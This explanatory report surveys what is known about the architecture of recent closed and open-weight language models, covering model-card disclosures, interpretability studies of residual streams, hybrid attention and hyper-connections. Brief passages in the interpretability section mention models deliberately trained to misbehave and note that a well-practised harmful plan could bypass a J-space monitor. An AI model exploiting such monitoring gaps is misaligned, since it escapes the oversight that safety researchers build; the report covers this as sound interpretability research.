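Both companies have published complete designs of earlier models. In March 2024 xAI released the weights of Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts transformer with 314 billion parameters, 64 layers and a width of 6,144. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with 405 billion parameters, 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Meta chose a standard transformer over a mixture-of-experts model because it expected training to be more stable.

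These figures don't describe the current Grok models or Meta's newer Muse series. At an investment conference in November 2025, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. We can't work out the number of layers from these totals. We also can't work out how much computation each token takes without knowing what share of the parameters the model uses for it.

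### The record in one table

The last column covers layers, width, parameters, attention type and recurrence (whether the model reuses its blocks or carries a hidden state from token to token).

| Model | Date | Document | Statement on architecture | Details left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Research paper | GPT-2's design with some sparse attention; 96 layers, width 12,288, 175 billion parameters | Exact pattern of the sparse attention |
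| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Technical report | "Transformer-style model" | All five |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | Model card | Transformer | All five |
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | Technical report | Transformer decoders; multi-query attention as an example | Layers, width, recurrence, and parameters of the larger versions |
| Grok-1 | March 2024 | Released weights | Mixture-of-experts transformer; 64 layers, width 6,144, 314 billion parameters | None |
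| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Research paper and released weights | Transformer without experts; 126 layers, width 16,384 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 | August 2025 | Deep Think model card | Sparse mixture-of-experts transformers | All five |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Model card | Sparse mixture-of-experts, "transformer-based model" | All five |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | System card, introduction and training section | "Large language model" | All five, and the type of network |
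| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | System card, data and training section; EU summary | None | All five, and the type of network |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Model card, as summarised by thezvi | None in the summary | Unclear from the summary |

### How much the statements prove

Companies prepare system cards and model cards carefully, and a false statement in one would be embarrassing and perhaps legally risky, so it is safe to believe Google that Gemini 3 Pro is a transformer in some sense. But "transformer-based" is a broad term. Of the five departures from the 2017 design, it clearly excludes only a network with no attention at all. A company could fairly use it for a hybrid, a looped model or a model that passes on hidden states instead of text.

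"Sparse mixture-of-experts" is more informative because it describes a particular part of the network, the feed-forward layers. It doesn't specify how the attention layers work or how many times the model applies each block.

A statement about one model may not apply to the next. Google DeepMind writes that Gemini 3 Pro is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", and OpenAI uses nearly the same words about Astra. So a full description of GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't establish Astra's design. But the phrase isn't evidence of a new architecture, since OpenAI also trained GPT-3 from scratch and gave it almost the same design as GPT-2.

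Even a statement about a named product may not apply to every answer it gives. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and therefore the same architecture, and differ only in their safeguards. But when Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about certain high-risk subjects, Anthropic's apps pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. OpenAI says in a footnote that the GPT-5.6 Sol used in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the version it sells to programmers. Anyone who tests a closed model from outside therefore has to check which network produced each answer.

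Statements by named staff can be more specific than a model card, but how strong they are as evidence depends on the context. Hassabis was announcing a particular model in a company post, while part of Musk's remark was about a model xAI had not yet released. Context also matters for a comment on depth by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, which is relevant to whether Astra loops its layers.

The lack of architectural details about Astra and Fable 5 is easy to over-interpret. OpenAI has withheld such details about its main models since 2023, so it would probably have left them out of the Astra card whether or not the design had changed. A change in what a company usually discloses would be more informative. If Google has dropped the word "transformer" from the Gemini 4 card after using it for successive Gemini generations, that would be some reason to suspect a change, but a weak one, because Google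 could have become more secretive about the same design.

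## What is published about the residual streams of closed models?

Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, have published measurements of the residual streams of several closed Claude models. These papers are the most direct public evidence that closed production models have a residual stream, because the researchers can read and change vectors that outsiders never see. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 does not specify a type of network.

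In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues published a much broader study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They ran most experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated key ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and did some analyses on Opus 4.6. They also compared a finished model with its earlier base version and examined two models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

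The paper treats all of these as transformers and describes the residual stream as "a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to". It also says the processing it measures happens within a single feedforward pass, so information goes up through the layers once per token, without looping back to earlier layers.

### The Jacobian lens

The paper's main tool, the Jacobian lens, turns the vector at an intermediate layer into a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final projection directly to that vector, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This works near the end of the network but gives mostly noise earlier on. The Jacobian lens adds an estimate of what the remaining layers do on average:

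1. Run the model on a prompt and record the residual stream, h, at one layer and one token position.
2. Calculate how a slight change to h would change the stream at the end of the network, both at the same position and at every later one. The result is a Jacobian, a square table of derivatives with one row and one column for each number in the stream.
3. Average these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
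4. To read a particular vector, multiply it by J, normalise it, and apply the model's final projection, W.

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Averaging over a thousand prompts removes effects that are specific to one prompt. For example, pushing the stream towards "spider" might raise the score of "8" in a question about legs, but not in most other texts. The average shows which word a direction in the stream generally makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text.

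Researchers can also use the lens to edit the stream. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component with "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, these swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Later layers therefore use what the lens finds, at least in most of these cases.

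### What the lens finds at each depth

The paper gives depth as a percentage of the network. In Sonnet 4.5, the layers fall into three bands.

| Depth | What the lens shows |
|---|---|
| Up to about 38% | Mostly noise |
| About 38% to 92% | Concepts relevant to the task, often ones that are in neither the input nor the output |
| Above about 92% | The next token |

The lens may cause the noise in the early layers, because it has to approximate more of the network the further a layer is from the end. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and tracked the residual stream without the lens. In early layers, the vector moved smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something does change at that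 depth, but Gurnee and colleagues still do not know whether the early layers contain concepts that the lens fails to read.

Opus 4.5 gave a clear example of serial computation. Asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it answered 49 without writing out any steps. The lens ranked 21 highest at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 highest about eight percentage points later, and 49 highest only in the final layers. Opus 4.5 may therefore make better use of its late layers than Llama 3.1 70B, but a few sums are not enough to establish this.

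### A small part of the stream

Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the part of the stream that the lens can read. It contains every positively weighted sum of a small number of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25. At any layer, it accounts for at most 10% of the stream's variance, a measure of how much the vectors differ from one text to another.

This small part has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then tried to replace its choice by editing the stream. Only 6–7% of the variance of a typical concept's vector lay in the J-space. Swapping that part alone put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector, scaled to the same size.

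They also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten strongest word directions at every position across a band of layers, except for words the model was already likely to output next. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and kept roughly its normal scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero under the heaviest suppression. In translation, summarising and writing sonnets, it did much worse than an unaltered Haiku 4.5.

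On mathematics problems, suppression did much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The paper's explanation is that the written steps hold intermediate results that would otherwise have to stay in the stream.

Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network also amplified these directions about ten times as much as random directions. When the researchers disabled the 1% of attention heads that best copied J-space content between positions, the rate at which the model could report a concept planted in its stream fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not lower the rate. These results suggest that many layers and heads in a production model share a format in its stream, whereas the channels in *Talking Heads* linked particular layers.

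### Limits and outside responses

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary, so "blackmail" appears as "black". Its lists of active words do not show how the words relate, and some lists make no sense to the researchers. The researchers do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. They also warn that a well-practised behaviour could bypass the J-space, so monitoring it alone would not catch every harmful plan.

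The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark. They see the lack of recurrent activity within a forward pass as a key difference from the brain, but say successive layers might partly make up for it. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness consider the results the most significant evidence of their kind so far. They remain very uncertain whether language models have experiences, and have doubts about parts of the case for a workspace.

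Dehaene and Naccache worked from drafts and discussions with one of the paper's authors, so their description of Claude as feedforward is not independent confirmation. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. His replication makes the findings more credible, but also means that a J-space doesn't indicate anything unusual in Claude's design.

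### Turning the stream into text

Two months before the workspace paper, another Anthropic team published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which tries to describe the whole residual-stream vector in ordinary language. The team trained two copies of a model together. The first takes a vector from a middle-to-late layer and writes a description of it, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original.

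The team applied this to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the reconstructions recovered 60–80% of the variance. The descriptions helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They suggested that the model had mistaken the user for a native Russian speaker. That led the team to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language.

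The training does not require descriptions to be true, and some contain false details, such as the name of a king the text never mentions. The team therefore looks for themes that recur over several tokens and checks them by other means. In one test, they edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the change back into a vector and added it to the residual stream of Opus 4.6. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time.

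The researchers multiply the vector by a constant and give it to the first copy in place of a token's embedding. The vector, which comes from deep in the network, must therefore have the same number of dimensions as an embedding, as one would expect of a residual stream.

### Neurons and open models

Both methods describe directions in the stream. Other researchers have returned to studying the individual neurons that write to it. Many researchers had given up on neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) explains that each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds one fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is.

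Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the same contribution, "John", for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, so much of the stream seems to use one set of coordinates throughout.

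Two other works from 2026 support the return to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as compactly as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into simpler parts. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. Nanda objects in the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that knowing some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture.

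Shone and Dunlap's experiments on Llama show what one can learn about a residual stream when the weights are public. They are not evidence about Claude, even though Anthropic published the posts describing them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published a comparable study of GPT-4, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Leo Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the model's residual stream, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. This confirms that GPT-4 has a residual stream, which readers could previously only infer from its technical report. But GPT-4 is several generations older than GPT-6 Astra.

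In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe training small classifiers on Gemini's activations to detect misuse. Like the white-box analyses in Anthropic's system card, this work reveals little about architecture.

### From interpretability to architecture

The workspace paper's measurements, as well as its description of the Claude models, are evidence that those models have residual connections. A residual layer has the derivative I + F′, so a stack of them tends to pass a change in the stream forwards partly unaltered. Gurnee and colleagues measured this by comparing the Jacobian lens with the logit lens, which is equivalent to setting J to the identity, I. At about 58% of the depth, the two lenses' directions for the same word had a cosine similarity of around 0.7, and this approached 1 near the end. The match at the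 last layer is true by definition, but nothing in a plain stack without shortcuts would favour a match with two-fifths of the network remaining.

The evidence against looping in these models is weaker because it rests on the paper's statements. The lens needs only a series of states, so it would also work on a model that produced 60 states by running the same 20 blocks three times. The paper lists the absence of recurrence as a weakness in its comparison with the brain. Looping in Claude would have strengthened that comparison, so the researchers had a reason to disclose it, although Anthropic might not have let them.

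The papers do not disclose the stream's width or the number of layers. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, which shows only that the model has at least about 25. The outside commentary refers to layers 9–13 and 18–22 where the paper has 38–54 and 75–92. These are positions in the list of 25 samples, numbered from 0, rather than real layer numbers, since 9/24 is 38% and 22/24 is 92%.

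The type of attention is also uncertain. The researchers analysed attention heads with queries, keys and values, so the network uses some attention. It could still be a hybrid, and the analysis doesn't show whether heads share keys and values.

Both Anthropic papers describe a single vector at each position. This makes it less likely that the models have several parallel streams, but the researchers could have summed the streams before analysing them, or left them out of a simplified description.

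These measurements may not apply to newer models. Anthropic released the four models in the workspace paper between September 2025 and February 2026, before Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues include one result from an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model that some people suspect loops its layers. Their method reconstructs the stream at one chosen point, so it could work with or without looping.

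## How far have models with published designs moved from the original transformer?

Anthropic's papers don't make clear which type of attention Claude uses, but anyone can look this up for an open-weight model. The largest open-weight models now have trillions of parameters and perform nearly as well as closed models on many tests, so they are the best public examples of how developers build large language models in 2026.

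The table uses figures from the developers' reports and model cards. A layer counts as full attention if it compares each token with every earlier token individually.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Layers | Full-attention layers | Residual path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 61 | None | Four parallel streams |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 93 | 24 (26%) | Layers choose among earlier layers' outputs |
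| Qwen3.8-Max (open version) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 92 | 23 (25%) | Single stream |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 78 | None | Single stream |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | 3 billion | 52 | 6 of the 29 that mix tokens (21%) | Single stream |

Nvidia counts feed-forward layers separately in Nemotron, so its count of 52 layers is not comparable with the other figures. Nvidia also makes a much larger version, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters.

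None of these models meets the strictest definition of a transformer, but people still call them transformers. DeepSeek writes in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that the series retains the transformer architecture. NVIDIA (2026) lists the architecture type of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as "Transformer", although three-quarters of its layers use linear attention. Google could be using the term "transformer-based" just as broadly.

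### Experts

All five models use a mixture of experts. The model card for Qwen3.8-Max, from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives enough dimensions to work out where the model's parameters are. Each block has 512 routed experts and one shared expert that processes every token. The router uses each token's vector to score the 512 experts and selects ten. The block then adds up the ten outputs, weighted by the scores. Each expert has three 8,192 × 2,048 matrices, or about 50.3 million parameters in total.

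All experts: 513 × 50.3 million × 92 blocks ≈ 2.37 trillion

Experts used for one token: 11 × 50.3 million × 92 blocks ≈ 51 billion

The experts hold about 98% of the model's parameters. Most of the other 44 billion active parameters are in the attention layers, which every token uses.

Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. It also shrinks the token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the experts process it, so each expert needs half as many parameters. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses the same method, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

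The router is hard to train. If it sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold those few become a bottleneck. DeepSeek counters this by adjusting each expert's score according to how many tokens the expert has been receiving. Its engineers still saw sudden jumps in the training loss, which they traced to extreme values in the expert layers. They found that choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters stopped the jumps, but they don't fully understand why. In the first three blocks of V4, a fixed rule chooses the experts from the token's identity alone.

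### Compressed and sparse attention

DeepSeek V4 makes attention cheaper in long texts with two kinds of layer, which mostly alternate. The first, compressed sparse attention, works in four steps:

1. It merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, using learned weights. Neighbouring entries overlap, so each draws on eight tokens.
2. A small scoring network estimates how relevant each entry is to the current token.
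3. The layer keeps the 1,024 entries with the highest scores.
4. Ordinary softmax attention reads those entries, along with the latest 128 tokens in uncompressed form.

The second kind, heavily compressed attention, merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. After a million tokens, a layer of the first kind reads 1,024 of its 250,000 entries, while a layer of the second kind reads all of its about 7,800 entries.

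At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much KV cache. Merging tokens loses detail, but DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with million-token texts.

Three months later, DeepSeek also changed how information flows between layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer network. Each layer of an ordinary transformer computes keys and values from its own input, but the upper 20 layers of V4.1-Flash compute their keys and values for long-range attention from the output of layer 20. Most tokens in a prompt can therefore skip most of the work in the upper half, which cuts the active parameters from 16 billion to 8 billion during prompt processing. These tokens have no complete residual stream from the bottom of the network to the top, though DeepSeek still calls the model a transformer.

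### A memory of fixed size

The memory of a linear-attention layer consists of one matrix, S, for each head, which the head updates at every token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) traces the version in K3, Kimi Delta Attention, back to an earlier design called Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3.8 uses. The update rule of Gated DeltaNet is

S(t) = α (I − β k kᵀ) S(t−1) + β k vᵀ

Here k and v are the key and value of the current token, and k has length 1. The numbers α and β, both between 0 and 1, are also computed from the token. The head reads from the memory S(t) by multiplying its transpose by a query q, so the output is S(t)ᵀ q.

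The rule first fades the whole memory by the factor α. It then moves the value stored for the key k a fraction β of the way towards the new value, v. For example, if the stored value is 6, the new value is 10, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5, the stored value fades to 5.4 and then moves halfway to 10, giving 7.7. Values stored under keys at right angles to k are changed only by the fading.

Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate fading factor for each row of the matrix, so some information can fade faster than the rest. Because the order of the updates affects the result, the memory also carries information about word order. K3 has no other signal of position, even in its full-attention layers. Nemotron's Mamba-2 layers, which belong to a family called state-space models, use a similar rule without the correction. They fade the old memory and add the new value without first looking up what is there.

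In Qwen3.8-Max, each linear-attention layer has 128 heads, each with a 128 × 128 matrix, so the layer stores 2,097,152 numbers however long the text is. A full-attention layer in the same model adds 2,048 numbers to its KV cache for every token, so it needs more memory than a linear-attention layer once the text exceeds 1,024 tokens. The following table assumes two bytes per number.

| Tokens in context | 69 linear layers | 23 full-attention layers | If all 92 layers used full attention |
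|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.29 GB | 0.10 GB | 0.39 GB |
| 262,144 | 0.29 GB | 24.7 GB | 98.8 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 0.29 GB | 94.2 GB | 376.8 GB |

The hybrid design cuts memory use for long texts to about a quarter. The cache still grows in proportion to the text, because the remaining attention layers account for most of it. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash saves more memory by compressing cache entries, sharing them between layers and storing numbers in four bits. Its long-range cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 GB for a million tokens, about a hundredth of Qwen3.8's.

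### Why some attention remains

The main obstacle to using only linear layers is recall, the ability to retrieve a particular detail from earlier in the text. A linear-attention head with keys of 128 numbers can fit only 128 keys at right angles to one another. With more keys than that, writing one value disturbs others. Full attention stores every token's key and value separately, and softmax can put nearly all the weight on one token.

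In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Samy Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy texts whose length is exponential in its size, whereas a model with a fixed-size memory can't copy a text that holds more information than the memory. They also gave trained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. When the phone book was long enough, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

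Adding a few attention layers fixes most of this. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on the same data. The pure Mamba models did worse than the transformer on tasks that required copying or learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid with only 4 attention layers out of 56 beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* also reports that the hybrid design that became K3 outperformed full attention on both short and long texts when trained with the same recipe.

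Several developers have settled on roughly one full-attention layer in four. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) surveyed hybrid models and found that a quarter was the most common share this year. K3, released after the survey, uses full attention in 24 of its 93 layers.

That pattern may already be changing. On 4 November 2026, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which replaces all 24 full-attention layers with sparse ones. Raschka explains that a learned scorer in these layers selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token to attend to. According to SemiAnalysis, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has three linear-attention layers for every sparse one, so it has no full attention either. K3.1 Pro still keeps earlier tokens in its cache, and the scorer can select different ones at the next step. Designers seem to need the ability to look up any earlier token, but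 not to attend to all of them every time.

DeepSeek V4 is a transformer by the attention-based definition, since all its layers use some form of softmax attention. K3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Next qualify only if linear attention counts as attention.

### Diffusion and "post-transformer" designs

Diffusion language models fill in a passage over several rounds. In the most common kind, training hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the network learns to predict them from the rest. In each round of writing, the network predicts all the hidden tokens at once and keeps the most confident predictions. Filling in 256 tokens over 32 rounds takes 32 runs of the network, instead of the 256 needed to generate one token at a time.

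The network in a diffusion language model is often a transformer without the rule that each position can attend only to earlier ones. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), by Shen Nie and colleagues, describes LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter example that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. Later rounds can change the text at any position, which also changes the keys and values, so the software can't simply reuse a KV cache. Some newer models avoid this problem by writing one block of text after another and using diffusion only within each block.

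Diffusion models have been much smaller or weaker than the best models that write from left to right. LLaDA2.0, from late 2025, has 100 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 28 times as many. Gemini Diffusion, which Google demonstrated in May 2025, wrote nearly 1,500 tokens per second. It scored 40.4% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 56.5% for Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 93.5% for Kimi K3. Google is still developing the approach and released DiffusionGemma in June 2026, but that release isn't evidence that the main Gemini models use diffusion.

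Designs marketed as "post-transformer" have even less evidence at large scale. Pathway uses the label for BDH-CQ, part of its BDH family. Adrian Kosowski and colleagues at Pathway introduced BDH in *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025). It uses linear attention over a very large set of artificial neurons, few of which are active at once, and it applies the same weights at every layer. They found that, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, it matched a transformer of GPT-2's design with the same number of parameters. The largest of those models is 1/2,800 the size of K3, and many designs that work at that scale have not been tried at a larger one. *The Dragon Hatchling* describes BDH as attention-based, so whether it counts as "post-transformer" depends on the definition.

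Models with no attention at all are also small. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of 102 open designs, includes only a few, one of which, xLSTM, has 7 billion parameters.

### From open models to closed ones

The large open models are close enough to the frontier to be relevant to closed ones. When K3 came out in July, Kimi (2026), the Moonshot team behind it, wrote that it still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3.1 Pro has narrowed the gap. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 57.4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model therefore doesn't need a secret architecture to reach these scores, though the closed models may still have one.

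Closed developers face the same memory constraints. With full attention in every layer, a model with Qwen3.8's dimensions would need 377 GB of cache for one conversation of a million tokens, more than the 288 GB of memory on an Nvidia B300 chip. Google offers context windows of that size in Gemini, so it has a strong reason to shrink the cache. It could use sparse attention, linear layers or shorter attention windows in most layers.

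Companies also adopt each other's research quickly. GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's linear attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention and four-stream residual path. DeepSeek credits OpenAI's 2025 work for two techniques in V4, both of which OpenAI had used in gpt-oss. One lets an attention head read almost nothing when nothing is relevant, and the other limits extreme values in the feed-forward layers. Closed developers can use anything the open ones publish, so any that keep an older design do so by choice.

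Closed developers' open-weight models are more direct evidence about their flagships, though the designs differ. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alternates full attention with attention to the latest 128 tokens. GPT-3 used a similar pattern in 2020, which suggests that OpenAI kept it for years. Google's Gemma 4 also mixes layers that attend to nearby tokens with layers that attend to the whole text. But its largest version, with 31 billion parameters, has no experts, while Gemini 3 Pro is a mixture of experts, so their feed-forward layers differ. Google builds Gemma to run on a single machine, where a large store of rarely used experts is a disadvantage.

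Meta has released a model closer in size to a flagship, Muse Spark Open. Raschka (2026), in *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*, describes it as a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters that combines local and global attention. It shrinks vectors before they reach the experts, using the same method as K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Alibaba provides a small test of the inference. In July 2026, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* noted that a new flagship with 2.4 trillion parameters had appeared without details of its attention layers. Its size and timing match Qwen3.8-Max. The weights, which Alibaba published in August, show that exactly a quarter of the layers use full attention, as in other recent hybrids. The inference was correct, but it was an easy one because Alibaba had already used this layout in smaller models.

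Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing its weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had already previewed the Qwen4 architecture in August (Constantin, 2026, *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*), so the best guess is that Qwen4-Max combines linear and sparse attention in a ratio of three to one.

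The inference is weaker for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have released no recent flagship to compare with their smaller models. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best closed models by three to six months, and a new design could appear in a closed model in that time. Companies also have good reason to keep their most valuable ideas out of the models they give away. Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips, so they may accept complicated attention layers that a company with more computing power would avoid.

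All the largest open models use a mixture of experts, and Google says Gemini does too, so most closed flagships very likely do as well. They probably also use some method of reducing the computation that attention requires. It is much less certain that they use linear attention layers, since DeepSeek reached a context length of a million tokens without them. Open models provide the least evidence about looping. The looped ones are small, such as ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking with 2.6 billion parameters, so they can't show whether a company with far more computing power would loop a frontier model.

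## How is the residual stream itself being redesigned?

DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 change the residual path as well as attention. In an ordinary transformer, one vector of fixed width has to hold everything the layers have computed about a token, and each layer can only add to it. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 61 blocks of two layers each, so its 122 layers produce 122 vectors of 7,168 numbers for each token. An ordinary residual stream would have to fit these roughly 874,000 numbers into a single vector of 7,168. Each layer can read only the total, not the output of a particular earlier layer, and the outputs of late layers are small compared with that total.

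Widening the residual stream would help, but in an ordinary transformer the layers have to widen with it, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters in each block. The newer designs let the network carry more information between layers without making the layers larger.

### Hyper-connections

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single stream with several parallel ones. The team, at ByteDance, wanted to escape the choice between post-norm, which weakens gradients, and pre-norm, which weakens late layers. Their network learns how strongly to connect each layer to the streams:

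X(l+1) = H_res X(l) + h_postᵀ F(h_pre X(l))

- X(l) is a table with n rows, one for each stream. Each row is as wide as an ordinary residual stream, and all the rows start as copies of the token's embedding.
- h_pre holds n read weights. It combines the streams into one vector of ordinary width, which is the layer's input.
- F is the attention or feed-forward layer, including its normalisation.
- h_post holds n write weights, which set how much of the layer's output each stream receives.
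- H_res is an n × n matrix that mixes the streams with one another as they bypass the layer.

After the last block, the model adds the streams and predicts the next token from the sum. With one stream and every weight fixed at 1, the equation becomes x + F(x), the ordinary residual connection. In the version that worked best, the network computes part of each weight from the current contents of the streams, so the weights differ from token to token.

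Zhu and colleagues tested this on a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Streams | Validation loss | Average score on downstream tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual | 2.811 | 62.5 |
| 1, with learned weights | 2.819 | 62.3 |
| 2 | 2.802 | 63.0 |
| 4 | 2.781 | 63.8 |
| 8 | 2.778 | 62.8 |

Learned weights on a single stream didn't help, so the benefit in this test depended on having more than one stream. Going from four streams to eight barely changed the loss. A mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters and four streams reached the same loss 1.8 times faster than the ordinary design.

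### Why free mixing is unstable

An ordinary residual connection keeps gradients stable because the shortcut copies its input unchanged. Hyper-connections instead multiply the input by a matrix, H_res, so a signal that bypasses 60 layers is multiplied by 60 matrices in a row. If each one enlarges the signal by a factor of 1.1, it becomes 1.1⁶⁰, or about 300, times as large. Gradients pass through the same matrices in reverse, so they can explode or vanish as they do in a stack of layers without residual connections.

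*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening in a 27-billion-parameter model at DeepSeek. The training loss jumped at around step 12,000, and the combined mixing matrices could amplify a signal nearly 3,000-fold.

Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires H_res to be doubly stochastic, meaning that none of its entries is negative and every row and column sums to 1. The "manifold" is the set of all such matrices. The row sums make each new stream a weighted average of the old ones, and the column sums ensure that mixing leaves the total across the streams unchanged.

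Take two streams that hold one number each, 10 and 2, with this mixing matrix:

[[0.7, 0.3], [0.3, 0.7]]

The first stream becomes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and the second becomes 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. If the read weights are both 0.5, the layer receives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, taken from the streams before mixing. If it outputs 2 and the write weights are 1.5 and 0.5, it adds 3 to the first stream and 1 to the second.

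| Step | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| After mixing | 7.6 | 4.4 | 12 |
| Layer adds | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| After the layer | 10.6 | 5.4 | 16 |

The total grows only by what the layer writes. If the diagonal entries were 0.8 instead of 0.7, each row would sum to 1.1, and mixing alone would raise the total from 12 to 13.2. After 60 such layers, the total would be above 3,600.

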